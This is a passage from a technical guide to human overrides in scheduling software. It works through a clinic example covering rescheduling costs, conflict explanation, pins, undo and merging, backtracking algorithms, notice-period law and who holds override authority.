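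The fresh solve moves four patients besides P5. P1 and P2 swap hours, P4 goes to Ana at 11, and P6 keeps the same hour but gets a different therapist. The new schedule is valid and may be cheaper for the clinic, but the clinic now has to phone those four people.

The clinic can put a price on this disruption by having the solver minimise

schedule cost + λ × number of other patients moved.

Here λ (lambda) is how many minutes of staff time the clinic would give up to spare one patient a change. P5 isn't counted as a moved patient because P5 asked to move. If the repaired schedule uses C minutes and the fresh schedule uses 10 fewer, the totals are C + λ for the repaired schedule and C − 10 + 4λ for the fresh one. The repaired schedule has the lower total when 3λ is more than 10, which means λ is more than 3 minutes 20 seconds per patient moved. If each move takes a five-minute phone call,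 λ should be at least 5, so the repaired schedule is better.

A third schedule may be better than both the repair and the fresh solve. Suppose the whole saving comes from P6, who uses equipment already in Ana's room. Then the clinic can move P4 and P6, leave P1 and P2 alone, and still save the 10 minutes. With λ at 5, this schedule's total is C, compared with C + 5 for the repair and C + 10 for the fresh solve. Software that offers only "repair" and "start again" would not find this schedule. If λ is above 10, moving P4 alone is best.

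*Automated Conversion of Static to Dynamic Scheduler via Natural Language* (2024) formalizes this as the minimum perturbation problem. It consists of the old problem, its solution, the constraints to remove, the constraints to add, and a measure of distance between the old and new schedules. The paper favors keeping that distance small because users like stable schedules and because limiting change leaves the solver fewer schedules to search.

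The paper measures distance as the difference between old and new values. If those values are starting hours, P6's switch from Ben to Ana counts as no change, while a three-hour move counts three times as much as a one-hour move. Counting the patients whose appointments change would give all three changes the same weight. A patient who has a lift at a fixed time would probably agree with the count, but one who has seen Ben for years might mind a change of therapist most.

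Repairing a schedule isn't always easier than solving from scratch. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) proves that, even with the old schedule available, recovering from a disturbance is NP-hard in the worst case for each of the four kinds of disturbance it considers.

Trying each nurse's old shift first often helps in practice. Nabeshima and colleagues generated 50 test problems with 10 to 50 nurses, solved each for up to an hour, and then added 5% more shift requests. They compared methods that penalise changes, as in the formula above, with a search that tries the old shift first but may choose another. The methods did about equally well when the solver had to rebuild the whole schedule, but when it could keep some or all of the old one, the search that tried old shifts first improved the schedule faster within a minute and changed fewer shifts.

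Over an hour, small changes accumulated in that search because it periodically restarted from its latest schedule. MAPGEN also kept updating the schedule from which it measured change, to preserve the planner's latest edits. That makes sense while the planner is still drafting, but once patients have been told their times, the clinic should measure change from those times. Otherwise, ten repairs that each move one patient could leave ten patients with new times.

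### Showing the cost and recording the reason

Before the pin to Ben at 10 takes effect, the planner should see a message like "P4 moves from Ben at 10 to Ana at 11. One patient to call." If another schedule scores better but requires more moves, the screen can offer that too.

*Why Not?* (2026), a paper on explaining mission plans, proposes a message for when a user forces a task into a schedule. If the task fits, the software lists the tasks it displaced and the difference in the objective, and checks whether each of those tasks had to be displaced. Applied to the clinic's fresh solve, this check would show that P1 could have stayed at 9 with the new pin in force, and that P2 and P6 could also have kept their old slots, but P4 could not. Without the check, the planner might think that P5's request had forced all four moves, when the solver could have avoided three of them.

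However, testing each patient separately can remove too many names from the list. If one of two patients has to move and it doesn't matter which, each could stay when tested alone, so neither would be listed. The software can avoid this by keeping in place each patient who can stay while it tests the rest.

Not every override needs a confirmation. Moving P5 to Ben at 11 affects nobody else, so an undo button is enough. Moving it to Ben at 10 also affects P4, so it makes sense for the software to ask the planner to confirm before anyone texts P4. If the software asks about both moves, the planner will soon click through both confirmations without reading them.

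The planner should also record why they made the change; a few words are enough. Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens point out, in another paper from the 2005 workshop, that when people work on a schedule in shifts, each shift needs to leave traces of its choices for the next. With a note like "P5 has a lift at 10 until Friday", tomorrow's planner knows why the pin exists and when to remove it.

Recorded reasons can also show what the model is missing. At Yamanashi, developers spent about a year generating schedules every four weeks, asking a head nurse what was wrong with them, and revising the constraints. Later complaints from nurses led to new rules, including one that puts rest days next to requested leave. Nabeshima and colleagues still consider their model incomplete, because head nurses often recognise a requirement only when a schedule breaks it. If a clinic's planners keep overriding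 the solver for the same reason, the clinic should probably turn that reason into a constraint.

### When the pin leaves no valid schedule

Now suppose P5 asks for Ana at 10. P1 and P2 can each see only Ana, and only at 9 or 10. Pinning P5 to Ana at 10 means P1 and P2 both need her at 9, when she can see only one of them, so no valid schedule exists.

To show the planner why no valid schedule exists, the software can look for a minimal conflict, a set of constraints that can't all hold together but could if any one of them were dropped. *Why Not?* finds one by elimination. The software removes constraints one at a time, checking after each removal whether a valid schedule exists. If there still isn't one, the constraint isn't needed for the conflict and stays out; otherwise it goes back in.

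At the clinic, removing P3's, P4's or P6's requirement doesn't help, so all three stay out. Removing P1's requirement does help, because P1 could then see Ana at 11. Removing P2's requirement or the pin also helps, so the conflict consists of these three constraints. The *Why Not?* paper calls the result the smallest such set, but elimination guarantees only that nothing in it is superfluous. If a schedule has several conflicts, the one the planner sees depends on the order of removal, and there may be a smaller one.

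Each constraint in the conflict suggests something that the planner could do:

| What gives way | New arrangement | Others who move |
|---|---|---|
| The hour in P5's pin | P5 stays with Ana at 11, or takes 12 | Nobody |
| The therapist in P5's pin | P5 sees Ben at 10 | P4 |
| P2's requirement | P2 sees Ana at 11 | P2 |
| P1's requirement | P2 sees Ana at 9, P1 sees Ana at 11 | P1 and P2 |

The last two options depend on whether P1 or P2 can come at 11, which the planner would have to ask. The list is also based on the rule that Ana sees one patient at a time. If P1 and P2 could share a session, the problem would disappear, but the software can suggest this only if its designers made that rule negotiable.

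*Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (2024) describes a tool for assigning staff that gives users two ways to resolve several conflicts. They can take one conflict at a time and choose a constraint in it to relax, or they can start from a minimal set of relaxations that would fix the whole problem. If they accept only part of that set, the tool calculates a new one. Going one conflict at a time is easier to follow, but it can lead to unnecessary concessions. If the same pin appears in three conflicts, removing it resolves all three, but a planner who sees only the first might ring a patient instead. Bresina and colleagues considered looking for such shared constraints in MAPGEN, but warned that the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

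When no valid schedule exists, the Yamanashi system can also proceed without asking the user, by treating the hard constraints as soft ones that take priority over all the original soft constraints. It had to do this for 60% of the test problems. The head nurse gets a schedule to work on, but the solver has chosen which rules to break. That may be fine if the broken rule is an ambitious staffing target, but if it is P1's requirement, the clinic has booked someone who can't come. The screen must therefore at least show which rules the schedule breaks.

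Language models can turn a conflict into readable sentences, but they are less reliable at finding one. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) warn in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* that a model used alone may wrongly describe an alternative as impossible, or refer to "constraints" without naming any. Their method turns the user's question, such as "Why not Ana at 10?", into a constraint. A solver then finds the minimal conflict, and ordinary code arranges the conflicting constraints in a graph with a short description of each. The language model only writes the explanation. In tests on degree plans and project schedules, explanations from this method contained more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors than those written without the graph.

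In their method, the solver looks for a schedule that grants the user's wish and is at least as good as the current one. If it finds none, the wish may be impossible, like Ana at 10, or granting it may just make the schedule worse. A planner needs to know which, because they might accept ten extra minutes of staff time to keep a patient.

### Pins that disappear and pins that pile up

An override can be lost the next time the software solves the schedule from scratch. Suppose the planner gives P6 to Ben because the two get on well. If the software stores this only as a change to the current schedule, the next solve may give P6 to Ana again, because the solver's data doesn't include the planner's decision. The planner may not notice until P6 complains.

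To prevent this, the software has to store the pin as a constraint that every later run must satisfy. Prenzel and Ringwelski designed their pins this way, so that a planner can adjust a few jobs by hand and then let the solver optimise the rest. The Yamanashi system also forbids changes to fixed shifts, but a head nurse who edits a shift has to mark it as fixed in a separate step. Until then, the solver tries to keep the edit but may still change it. This is useful for trying things out, as long as the screen shows which edits the solver can change.

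Permanent pins cause the opposite problem. The clinic starts with 36 valid schedules. Pinning P5 to Ben at 10 leaves eight, then pinning P6 to Ben leaves four, P4 to Ana at 11 leaves two, and P1 to 9 leaves one. Each pin seemed harmless when the planner added it, but together they leave the solver no alternatives. If Ana has to be away at 11, the solver can't move P4 to Ben, who is free then, without breaking a pin.

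Planners need a way to find the pins that make a schedule impossible. *ASP-driven User-interaction with Clinguin* (2025) describes a tool for building interfaces in which the solver treats each user choice as an assumption it can withdraw. When choices clash, the interface can highlight a minimal set of them that can't hold together. A planner with 40 pins could then see the two that clash, which is much more useful than being told only that the schedule is impossible.

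A pin can also make the schedule worse without causing a conflict. The software can measure this effect by solving the problem again without the pin and comparing the results. If pinning P6 to Ben loses ten minutes every week, the planner may still think the pin is worthwhile, but they should be able to see the loss. An expiry date helps with forgotten pins. The pin for P5's lift, for example, could end on Friday unless someone renews it.

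### How often the software should ask

Every cancellation gives the solver another chance to improve the schedule, and a fast solver could propose a new one every few seconds. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) examines how this affects the person who has to consider the proposals. In a simulation, each participant supervised several unmanned vehicles that searched for targets and tracked them. Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the trial, a button lit up and a sound played if the software had a better plan. The participant could accept the new plan, reject it or try to modify it, and could also ask for one at any time.

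Frequent prompts increased workload and worsened mission performance. About 35% of participants said the automated planning frustrated them. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own also performed worse than those who followed the prompts. The evidence on prompt frequency is stronger, because the experimenters set the prompt rate. Operators chose whether to follow the prompts, and those with video game experience did so more often, so skill may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

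Letting people set the rate themselves seems natural. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 operators a dial that set the interval between prompts from one second to six minutes, or turned them off. Each operator did three 15-minute sessions, with the dial initially set to 30, 45 and 120 seconds in varying order. Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions.

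The starting value still had a strong effect. In sessions that began at 30 or 45 seconds, the median setting was the starting value. Operators found the fewest targets in the sessions that began at 30 seconds. The dial seemed to help with workload, which no longer differed between the starting intervals, but it did not improve overall performance. Because operators were about equally busy in all three conditions, workload is a doubtful explanation for the worse results at 30 seconds.

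A clinic shouldn't copy the number of seconds from a military simulation, but the effect of the starting value is more likely to carry over, because people in many settings leave defaults alone. If the clinic's software interrupts the planner after every cancellation by default, a settings page won't help much. It would be better to start with few interruptions. The software could collect small improvements for a review at noon and interrupt only when a patient is about to make a wasted trip.

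Too many prompts can also hide the ones that matter. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends giving critical signals a distinct look or sound, because people may miss a signal on a crowded display. For example, a message that P4 has no slot should look different from a message that the solver has saved two minutes.

Scheduling software can annoy workers as well as planners, because some systems improve a schedule by repeatedly asking workers whether another time would suit them. In *Annoyance Modeling in Cooperative Personnel Scheduling*, Attig, Varga and colleagues (2026) simulated twelve employees who shared two machines and each had four jobs to run over five days. The scheduler proposed new times to reduce costs such as electricity, and the employees accepted or refused.

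The simulation used two models of annoyance. In one, each question added one point. In the other, a question added half a point if the employee accepted the suggested time and two points if they refused it, on the theory that a bad suggestion makes people feel ignored. Once an employee's total passed their personal limit, they refused everything, even times that would have suited them.

The researchers compared a scheduler that asked up to a fixed number of questions per round with one that chose its questions to maximise

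cost reduction − γ × expected annoyance,

where γ (gamma) sets how heavily annoyance counts. Both also ignored any question whose chance of acceptance was below a set threshold. Over 45,360 simulated runs, the second scheduler coped better with a badly chosen threshold. With a threshold of 40%, well below the best values of 70% to 80%, its costs were 10.4% lower for employees with low tolerance and 8.6% lower for those with higher tolerance.

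The employees were simulated, and the researchers programmed them to stop cooperating at a limit. The results therefore show what a scheduler could gain if people behave this way, but not whether they do. Attig and colleagues support the assumption with research on questionnaires, where people become less willing to respond as the number of requests grows.

The formula still helps decide whether a question is worth asking. Suppose P6 would save the clinic ten minutes by seeing Ana instead of Ben, and the software estimates a 40% chance of a yes. The expected saving is four minutes. Under the second model, the expected annoyance is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.4 points, so the question is worth asking only if the clinic values a point of annoyance at less than about 2.9 minutes. With a 90% chance of a yes, the limit rises to almost 14 minutes. A planner who knows how well P6 gets on with Ben would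 put the chance far below 40% and leave P6 alone.

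## Backtracking in the search, on the screen and in the world

A solver may move P5 in and out of a slot many times without affecting anyone, because nobody at the clinic has seen a schedule yet. If the planner presses undo, a colleague may lose an hour's work. Once the clinic has texted P5, going back means sending another text and perhaps causing a wasted journey.

### Fourteen dead ends or three

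The simplest method of search backtracking is chronological: the solver always returns to its most recent choice. At the clinic it works like this:

1. Take the next patient in the order.
2. Try that patient's slots in turn and use the first one that breaks no constraint. If everyone now has a slot, stop. Otherwise return to step 1.
3. If no slot works, this is a dead end. Take the previous patient out, cross off the slot they had, and try their next one.
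4. If there is no previous patient to return to, no valid schedule exists.

Suppose the solver takes the six patients in the order P5, P1, P3, P4, P6, P2, and tries Ana's slots from 9 to 12 before Ben's. P5 gets Ana at 9 and P1 gets Ana at 10. P2 needs one of those two slots, so a valid schedule is no longer possible, but the solver doesn't detect this until it reaches P2, the last patient. It then moves P6 and then P4, neither of which helps, while P3 stays with Ben at 9.

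| P5 | P1 | Slots tried for P4 | Slots tried for P6 | Dead ends at P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana 9 | Ana 10 | Ana 11, Ben 10, Ben 11 | Ana 12, Ben 12 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Ana 10 | Ana 9 | Ana 11, Ben 10, Ben 11 | Ana 12, Ben 12 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Ana 11 | Ana 9 | Ana 10 | Ana 12, Ben 12 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Ana 11 | Ana 9 | Ben 10 | Ana 12 | 0 (P2 gets Ana at 10) |

That makes 14 dead ends at P2. The first 12 happened because P5 was in one of Ana's first two hours, and no change to P4 or P6 could have fixed that.

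Conflict-directed backjumping goes back to a choice that helped cause the failure. *Conflict-Directed Backjumping Revisited* (Chen and van Beek, 2011) explains that the solver keeps a conflict set for each variable (here, each patient), which lists the earlier patients whose placements ruled out one of that patient's slots. At a dead end, the solver returns to the most recently placed patient in the set and skips everyone placed since. It also adds the rest of the set to that patient's own conflict set, so that if that patient has no slots left either, it can go back to another patient whose placement contributed to the failure.

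| Dead end at P2 | Who has Ana at 9 and 10 | Where the solver returns | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | P5 and P1 | P1, which has no other slot, then P5 | P5 moves to Ana at 10 |
| Second | P1 and P5 | P1, which has no other slot, then P5 | P5 moves to Ana at 11 |
| Third | P1 and P4 | P4 | P4 moves to Ben at 10 |

After the third change, P6 takes Ana at 12 and P2 takes Ana at 10. The solver reaches the same schedule as before, but with three dead ends at P2 instead of 14. It could safely skip P3, P4 and P6 in the first two jumps because none of them had a slot that P2 could use.

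With the same order of patients, backjumping never visits more partial schedules than chronological backtracking. A better order can remove backjumping's advantage. If the clinic's solver places the patients with the fewest possible slots first (P3, P1, P2, P6, P4, P5), neither method meets a dead end. Chen and van Beek prove that for any backjumping search, some order lets chronological backtracking do at least as well. But their proof builds that order from the finished backjumping search, so a solver can't use the proof to find the order beforehand. In their experiments, backjumping made some searches faster by orders of magnitude, even in a solver that checked for future conflicts after each choice.

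Backjumping can throw away good work. In *Dynamic Backtracking*, Ginsberg gives the example of colouring a map of the United States so that neighbouring states differ. A solver colours the states along the Mississippi, then some western states, then the whole east, and gets stuck in the west. Backjumping correctly returns to the western states coloured earlier, but erases the east. Ginsberg points out that a person would leave the east alone. His method does too, keeping the choices it jumps over and any still-valid reasons for rejecting a value.

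At the clinic, this method could leave P3 with Ben at 9, P4 with Ana at 11 and P6 with Ana at 12. P5 would try Ana at 9, then Ana at 10, then Ben at 10. The third option works, after only two dead ends at P2. The search should also be easier to follow on screen, because fewer patients change slots.

Solvers can also learn from a dead end. According to *Generalizing CDCL with Graph Backtracking* (2026), this is standard in SAT solvers, which decide whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold. After the first dead end at the clinic, such a solver could record that P5 can't have Ana at 9 and never try that assignment again. Chronological backtracking has recently returned to some SAT solvers, in a form that also learns from dead ends but goes back less far.

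Rules that a solver has learned can become invalid when people change the problem. If the planner pins P1 to Ana at 9, the solver may learn that P2 must have Ana at 10. When the planner removes the pin, the software has to delete that rule too, or it will keep rejecting valid schedules.

### What the solver may take back without asking

In the search above, the solver chose P5's slot, so it was free to change it. Now suppose that the planner had pinned P5 to Ana at 9. The solver reaches P2, finds no slot, and goes back to P1 and then to P5. Unless the software marks the pin as different, the solver treats P5's slot like any other choice. It moves P5, finds a valid schedule and reports success. The planner sees a complete timetable with no errors and may not notice that P5 has moved.

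The solver should stop at that point and report that the pin leaves one slot for both P1 and P2. Programmers can ensure this by setting the pins before the search begins and treating any need to change them as failure. The conflict sets then identify the patients involved, which helps the software explain the problem.

A sensible rule is that the solver may withdraw a choice without being asked only if it made the choice itself and nobody has relied on it yet. For example, the solver may have picked Ben at 10 for P4 without human input, but once P4 has arranged a lift for that time, the solver shouldn't withdraw the slot unless asked.

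### Undo, snapshots and what-if versions

An ordinary undo button works from a stack, a list of edits from which the software takes the newest first. When the planner undoes an edit, the software moves it to a second stack so that the planner can redo it. Stewen and Kleppmann (2024), in *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers*, explain that most software empties the redo stack as soon as the user makes a new edit. Otherwise "redo" could lead to several later versions, and the user would have to choose one. The text editor Vim is unusual in keeping all of them, in a tree.

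Stewen and Kleppmann note that people often use undo just to look at an earlier version, and then redo everything. Five undos followed by five redos should therefore restore the same document. Scheduling software must store the solver's output to guarantee this, because running the solver again on redo could produce a different valid schedule. One press of the "solve" button may move 20 patients, and the planner should be able to undo that in one step.

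When a user halted MAESTRO, the space-mission scheduler, it normally finished placing the current activity and updated the resources before stopping, so the user didn't have to take over a half-made placement. Users could also save temporary or permanent snapshots. Geoffroy and colleagues describe how a user could build part of a schedule, save it, and then complete it in different ways to compare the results. The clinic's planner could save the schedule once P1, P2 and P3 have slots, then compare different ways to place the rest.

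What-if versions let people work on several copies of a schedule at once, but the copies are hard to merge afterwards. Prenzel and Ringwelski designed their software for water suppliers who wanted to try out different scenarios for parts of a future schedule.

*Baseline* (Edwards and Petricek, 2025) describes an experimental data system in which users start a new version by copying a document together with its history. Most version control compares the saved states before and after a change. Baseline instead records the operations that users perform, which preserves more of what they intended. If a planner moves P4 from Ben at 10 to Ben at 11, a comparison of saved timetables could show this as a cancelled appointment and a new booking, and P4 might get two alarming messages instead of one.

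Recording operations doesn't ensure that a merged schedule is valid, though. In the clinic's original schedule, Ben is free at 11. In one copy, a planner moves P5 from Ana at 11 to Ben at 11. In another, a colleague moves P4 from Ben at 10 to Ben at 11. Each copy is valid, but the merged schedule has two patients with Ben at 11, and a merge that checks only for competing edits to the same patient misses the conflict. The software has to check every hard constraint again after a merge, and a planner has to choose between P4 and P5 if both moves mattered.

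### Undoing one old edit

Sometimes a planner wants to undo an edit from this morning and keep everything since. Researchers call this selective undo, and it runs into a similar problem. Suppose the planner makes two changes to the original schedule:

| | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, at the start | P3 | P4 | free | P6 |
| Ana, at the start | P1 | P2 | P5 | free |
| Ben, after P5 moves to him | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
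| Ana, after P5 leaves her | P1 | P2 | free | free |
| Ben, after P4 moves to Ana | P3 | free | P5 | P6 |
| Ana, after P4 moves to her | P1 | P2 | P4 | free |

Both changes are valid, but the second depends on the first because it uses the slot that P5 left. If the planner now undoes only the first, P5 returns to Ana at 11, where P4 already is.

Edwards and Petricek's system recognises some dependencies of this sort. For example, someone must create a list before a user can add an item to it, so the system can't move the second operation ahead of the first. A schedule has many more dependencies, because any two activities that need the same room or person can conflict.

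The software could refuse to undo the edit, as *swap then undo*, an early method for shared text editors, sometimes did. *A Constraint-based Approach for Generating Transformation Patterns* (2015) explains that this method swapped the old edit with each later one until it was last in the history, then reversed it, but refused if any swap was impossible. Some later methods can undo any edit, but they were built for documents, which have no equivalent of two appointments needing the same therapist.

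A scheduler could undo P4's move as well, which restores the original schedule but loses a change the planner wanted to keep. Or it could ask the planner why they want the undo. If the planner only wants P5 away from Ben at 11, Ben at 10 and Ana at 12 are both free. If P5 has to go back to Ana at 11, the solver can keep it there and move P4 back to Ben.

### When undo deletes a colleague's work

When several planners edit the same schedule, it isn't obvious whose edit the undo button should reverse. *Just Undo It* (2024) distinguishes local undo, which affects only the user's own changes, from global undo, which covers everyone's. It also describes undo limited to selected objects or to a region, and at the clinic that region might be Ben's column.

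Global undo can baffle a planner who tries to reverse their own change to Ana's morning and instead reverses a colleague's change to Ben's afternoon, which may not be on the screen. Stewen and Kleppmann tested six widely used programs, including Google Sheets, Microsoft Excel Online and Figma, and none used global undo. Five used local undo. The sixth, Miro, blocked undo when another user had since changed the same object.

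Local undo can still delete someone else's work. Suppose a planner moves P5 from Ana at 11 to Ben at 11, and P5 then rings the planner's colleague, who changes the appointment to Ana at 12. If the first planner presses undo, the system restores the state before that planner's own last edit. This erases the colleague's change and puts P5 back with Ana at 11, so P5, who expects a 12 o'clock appointment, arrives an hour late.

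Stewen and Kleppmann prefer local undo because people can be expected to know only about their own changes. This is reasonable, but they surveyed how programs behave and did not test what users want. The argument also seems weaker for schedules than for the coloured rectangles in their examples, because somebody may already have promised the patient the new time. For appointments, the clinic should probably block the undo, as Miro does, then show the planner the colleague's later change and let the planner decide.

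Restoring a snapshot can do much more damage. If a planner restores the version from before lunch, the schedule loses every change anyone has made since. The software should list those changes by person before restoring. It should also save the restored version as a new one and keep the current version, so that colleagues can recover lost work. Stewen and Kleppmann's method similarly treats an undo as a new operation added to the history.

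### Commitment points in a shift roster

So far the clinic could still go back to an earlier schedule with little disruption. A commitment point is the moment after which changing an assignment causes real-world disruption. Publishing a shift roster is an obvious commitment point, but there are later ones. In a 2026 consultation on cancelled shifts, the UK government explains that workers who accept a shift may pay for travel, arrange childcare and turn down other work, and may not get the money back. It cites the Living Wage Foundation, a charity, which found that a quarter of workers with varying hours have had shifts cancelled unexpectedly.

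New York City makes fast food restaurants pay for late schedule changes. The table uses the amounts in *NYC Fast Food Workers' Rights*, a city notice that employers must display. Suppose a restaurant cuts a worker's shift by mistake and then wants to restore it.

| Stage | Notice | What the worker may have done | Premium for the cut | Premium for adding the hours back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 14 days or more | Nothing yet | None | None |
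| Published | 7 to 14 days | Turned down other work | $20 | $10 |
| Travel arranged | 1 to 7 days | Paid for a ticket or a childminder | $45 | $15 |
| Last day | Less than 24 hours | Set out for work | $75 | $15 |
| Shift begun | None | Worked part of the shift | $75 | $15, if any of it is left |

Only the notice periods and the premiums come from the city. The second column of premiums assumes that restoring the hours counts as another change. The worker may also refuse additional hours, so the restaurant could pay $45 for the cut and still be short-staffed.

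Placing "travel arranged" in the last week is a guess, because the software records when it published the roster and when each shift starts, but not when a worker bought a ticket. Unless workers enter that date, it's safest to assume that they start making arrangements as soon as they see the roster.

The software also has to record who asked for a change, because that can affect the pay. New York requires no premium if workers swap shifts with each other or ask for the change themselves in writing.

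### Frozen periods

A frozen period is a stretch of the schedule that the solver may not change in its normal runs. *Continuous planning*, part of the documentation for the Timefold solver, describes a roster that the solver replans every four days. Each run covers twelve days, but the employer publishes only the first four, so the solver plans each shift three times before employees see it. The employer keeps the earlier drafts private because they change too much.

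The right length for the frozen period depends on what people need to arrange. Timefold's *Repeated planning*, an older page, suggests that nurses might need three weeks' notice because they plan their personal lives around the roster.

Freezing a shift stops the solver from going back to change it. Suppose only two nurses can run a certain machine, and the solver gives both of them long shifts at the end of this week. The published week looks fine, but next week both nurses need rest and nobody can run the machine. The solver has reached a dead end that it can't undo, because the shifts that caused it are frozen. Timefold's documentation recommends drafting the schedule well past the part that the employer is about to publish, so that the solver finds such dead ends while it can still change the shifts that cause them. The solver also has to take past shifts into account, since someone who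 has worked three weekends in a row may be due one off.

In a design note for OptaPlanner, an open-source solver, Red Hat says that normal solving never changes a published shift, but that a manager can change one by hand when someone calls in sick. The manager may then want the solver's help finding the change that disturbs the fewest people.

Some activities can't wait even for that. If a fault occurred, MAESTRO gave experiments already in progress special treatment and coordinated its changes with the equipment, because removing a running experiment from the timetable doesn't switch off equipment such as a furnace.

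### Where approval should begin

Approval is most valuable just before a change becomes expensive to reverse. The earlier calculation for routine bookings can help find that point. Suppose a restaurant's software wants to cut shifts when it expects few customers, and a manager who earns $30 an hour takes two minutes to check each cut, so each check costs $1. If 5% of the cuts are mistakes and the manager catches half of those, each check saves an average of 2.5% of the cost of reversing a mistake. Checking therefore saves money if reversing a mistake costs more than $40.

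At the New York prices, cutting a shift by mistake and restoring it costs the restaurant $30 in the published stage and $60 in the last week before the final day. Counting only its own costs, the restaurant would require approval for cuts with less than seven days' notice. If each mistake also costs the worker $20 for a childminder, the total in the published stage is $50, and the restaurant should require approval as soon as the roster is out.

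While the roster is still a draft, checking each change separately wastes the manager's time, because the solver may reverse it on the next run. It makes more sense for the manager to review the part that is about to be published, while it can still be corrected without disrupting anyone. Notifying workers is the commitment point, so the manager has to approve the roster before the software sends the notification. If the software notifies workers at six and the manager reviews the roster at seven, the approval comes an hour too late.

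Laws can move these thresholds by changing how much a late change costs the employer. Parliament passed the UK's Employment Rights Act in December 2025, but the UK government's *Covering Note* (2026) stated in August that the measures on zero-hours contracts had not yet taken effect. Under the Act, employers will have to pay for shifts that they cancel, move or shorten at short notice. The government was still considering how much they should pay, and whether they should pay more when the notice is very short. In the meantime, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Zero hours contracts* (2026) only advises employers not to cancel work at the last minute. A scheduler should therefore keep the payment amounts and notice periods in settings that the employer can update.

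### Messages that undo can't recall

It's easy to build scheduling software in which undo reverses a change on the screen but not the message already sent about it. Suppose the clinic's planner moves P4 from Ben at 10 to Ben at 11, and the software texts P4 straight away. The planner notices that this was the wrong patient and presses undo. The screen shows P4 at 10 again, but P4 still has the text giving 11, so Ben waits for an hour and everyone at the clinic thinks the patient is late.

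Holding each text for five minutes would prevent most of these cases, because the planner could undo a change before the text goes out. After that, the button's label should change from "undo" to something like "move P4 back and send a new text", which describes what will happen. The software should also store the appointment time it last sent each patient, separately from the time in the schedule. Whenever the two differ and no message is waiting to go out, somebody has to ring the patient.

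The second text is a compensating action, a new action that makes up for some of the effects of an earlier one. Other examples are an apology, a taxi, a replacement shift or a payment. They rarely put everything back as it was. The UK consultation gives the example of Sam, who earns £14 an hour and loses a five-hour shift at short notice. If the compensation rate were 30%, he would get £21 of the £70 he expected. If he had already paid £40 for childcare that he couldn't cancel, he would be £19 out of pocket.

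Restoring a published schedule cannot give Sam back the other job he turned down for that day, or make P4 forget a confusing message. Software that offers to "restore" a schedule should therefore list the effects that will remain, for example that five people have already read the new times.

### When the solver keeps changing its mind

A solver that runs repeatedly can also cycle between two plans. If two versions of tomorrow's schedule are almost equally good, small changes in the data can make first one and then the other slightly better. A solver that always publishes the best schedule will then keep moving the same people back and forth, even though each run correctly solves the problem it was given.

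The usual remedy is to penalize each change, as λ does in the clinic's formula. Timefold's *Non-disruptive replanning* gives the example of a conference schedule with a 1,000-point penalty for moving a talk from its published time.

The penalty for moving a talk has to apply to its latest published time, just as the clinic should measure changes from the times patients have been told. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points and moving a talk from Monday to Tuesday would gain 1,100, so the solver moves it and the organisers tell the speaker. On the next run, new data reduce Tuesday's advantage to 900 points. If the software still has Monday as the published time, the penalty for Tuesday is larger than its advantage, and the solver moves the talk back. If the organisers had recorded Tuesday as the published time, the talk would stay there until Monday became better by more than 1,000 points.

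## Deciding who may override, and what the law requires

The clinic's planner can move P4 with one drag of the mouse. Suppose the manager decides that frequent changes are a sign of carelessness and starts counting them for the planner's annual review. The planner will soon make fewer changes, even though the software hasn't changed.

### Authority, time and protection

A control on the screen gives someone the means to override, but they also need authority, which requires the organisation to settle whose decision stands when a person and the software disagree. They also need time to review the decision before its commitment point, and protection from punishment when a reasonable override turns out badly.

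Protection is easy to neglect because blame falls unevenly. Suppose the planner and the solver disagree about ten slots, and the planner is right about seven. The clinic gains if the planner overrides all ten, but the log then shows three failures under the planner's name, and nobody notices the seven patients who turned up as planned. If the planner doesn't override, seven appointments go wrong and everyone blames the software. A planner who is worried about the review will accept the solver's choices.

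Managers can also have the opposite incentive. If they get into trouble for running short of staff but never for having idle staff, they will keep extra staff whether or not the software was right.

The person allowed to override the roster also has to be available to do it. If the software publishes the roster on Sunday evening and the only person with editing rights works Monday to Friday, nobody can change Monday morning's shift in time.

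### Who should hold the override

| Who can override | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduled worker | Knows their own limits and bears the cost | The work may fall on a colleague |
| The local manager | Knows the people and the day's conditions | May hoard staff or favour friends |
| A central team | Sees every site and can apply one standard | Sees mostly what the solver sees |
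| Nobody | Fast, consistent and closed to pressure | No remedy when the model is wrong |

The clinic could give Ben the right to refuse his 12 o'clock appointment, because he knows best whether he can stay that late. But P6 can only come at 12, so if Ben refused, Ana would have to see P6 and work four hours without a break. A worker's right to refuse therefore needs a rule about who takes over the work, or the least assertive colleague will end up with it.

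In American hospitals, local managers have traditionally had the power to override schedules. Stimpfel (2025) describes nursing management as responsible for scheduling, with staffing targets based on patient demand. Nurses' preferences are often considered, though not everywhere. A head nurse knows who has just had a terrible week and who can handle a difficult patient, and little of this is recorded in a database, but a head nurse may also favor friends when assigning the best weekends.

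A central team can lend a nurse from a quiet ward to a busy one, which neither ward's manager could arrange alone. It also has no friends on the ward to favour. However, it works largely from the data the solver has already used. It can catch a software fault or a badly chosen weight, but it won't know that two nurses on tonight's shift are both new to the unit unless somebody recorded it.

It makes sense to let nobody override some rules. A minimum rest period between shifts protects people best when no manager can waive it under pressure. Ruling out overrides can also make sense when decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve them, as with the Perseverance rover, whose staff set the limits beforehand. Somebody must still be able to change the rule or switch the software off.

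Most organisations will want to divide the authority by type of decision. Suppose the clinic opens a second site and a head office. Head office decides how many therapists each site gets, the planner decides which patients they see, and a therapist may refuse a change made on the day. If the planner pins Ben to the first site on Tuesday and head office moves him to the second, the software needs a rule for whose decision ranks higher. Otherwise the last change saved takes effect. The planner should also be able to see that head office removed the pin and who to contact about it.

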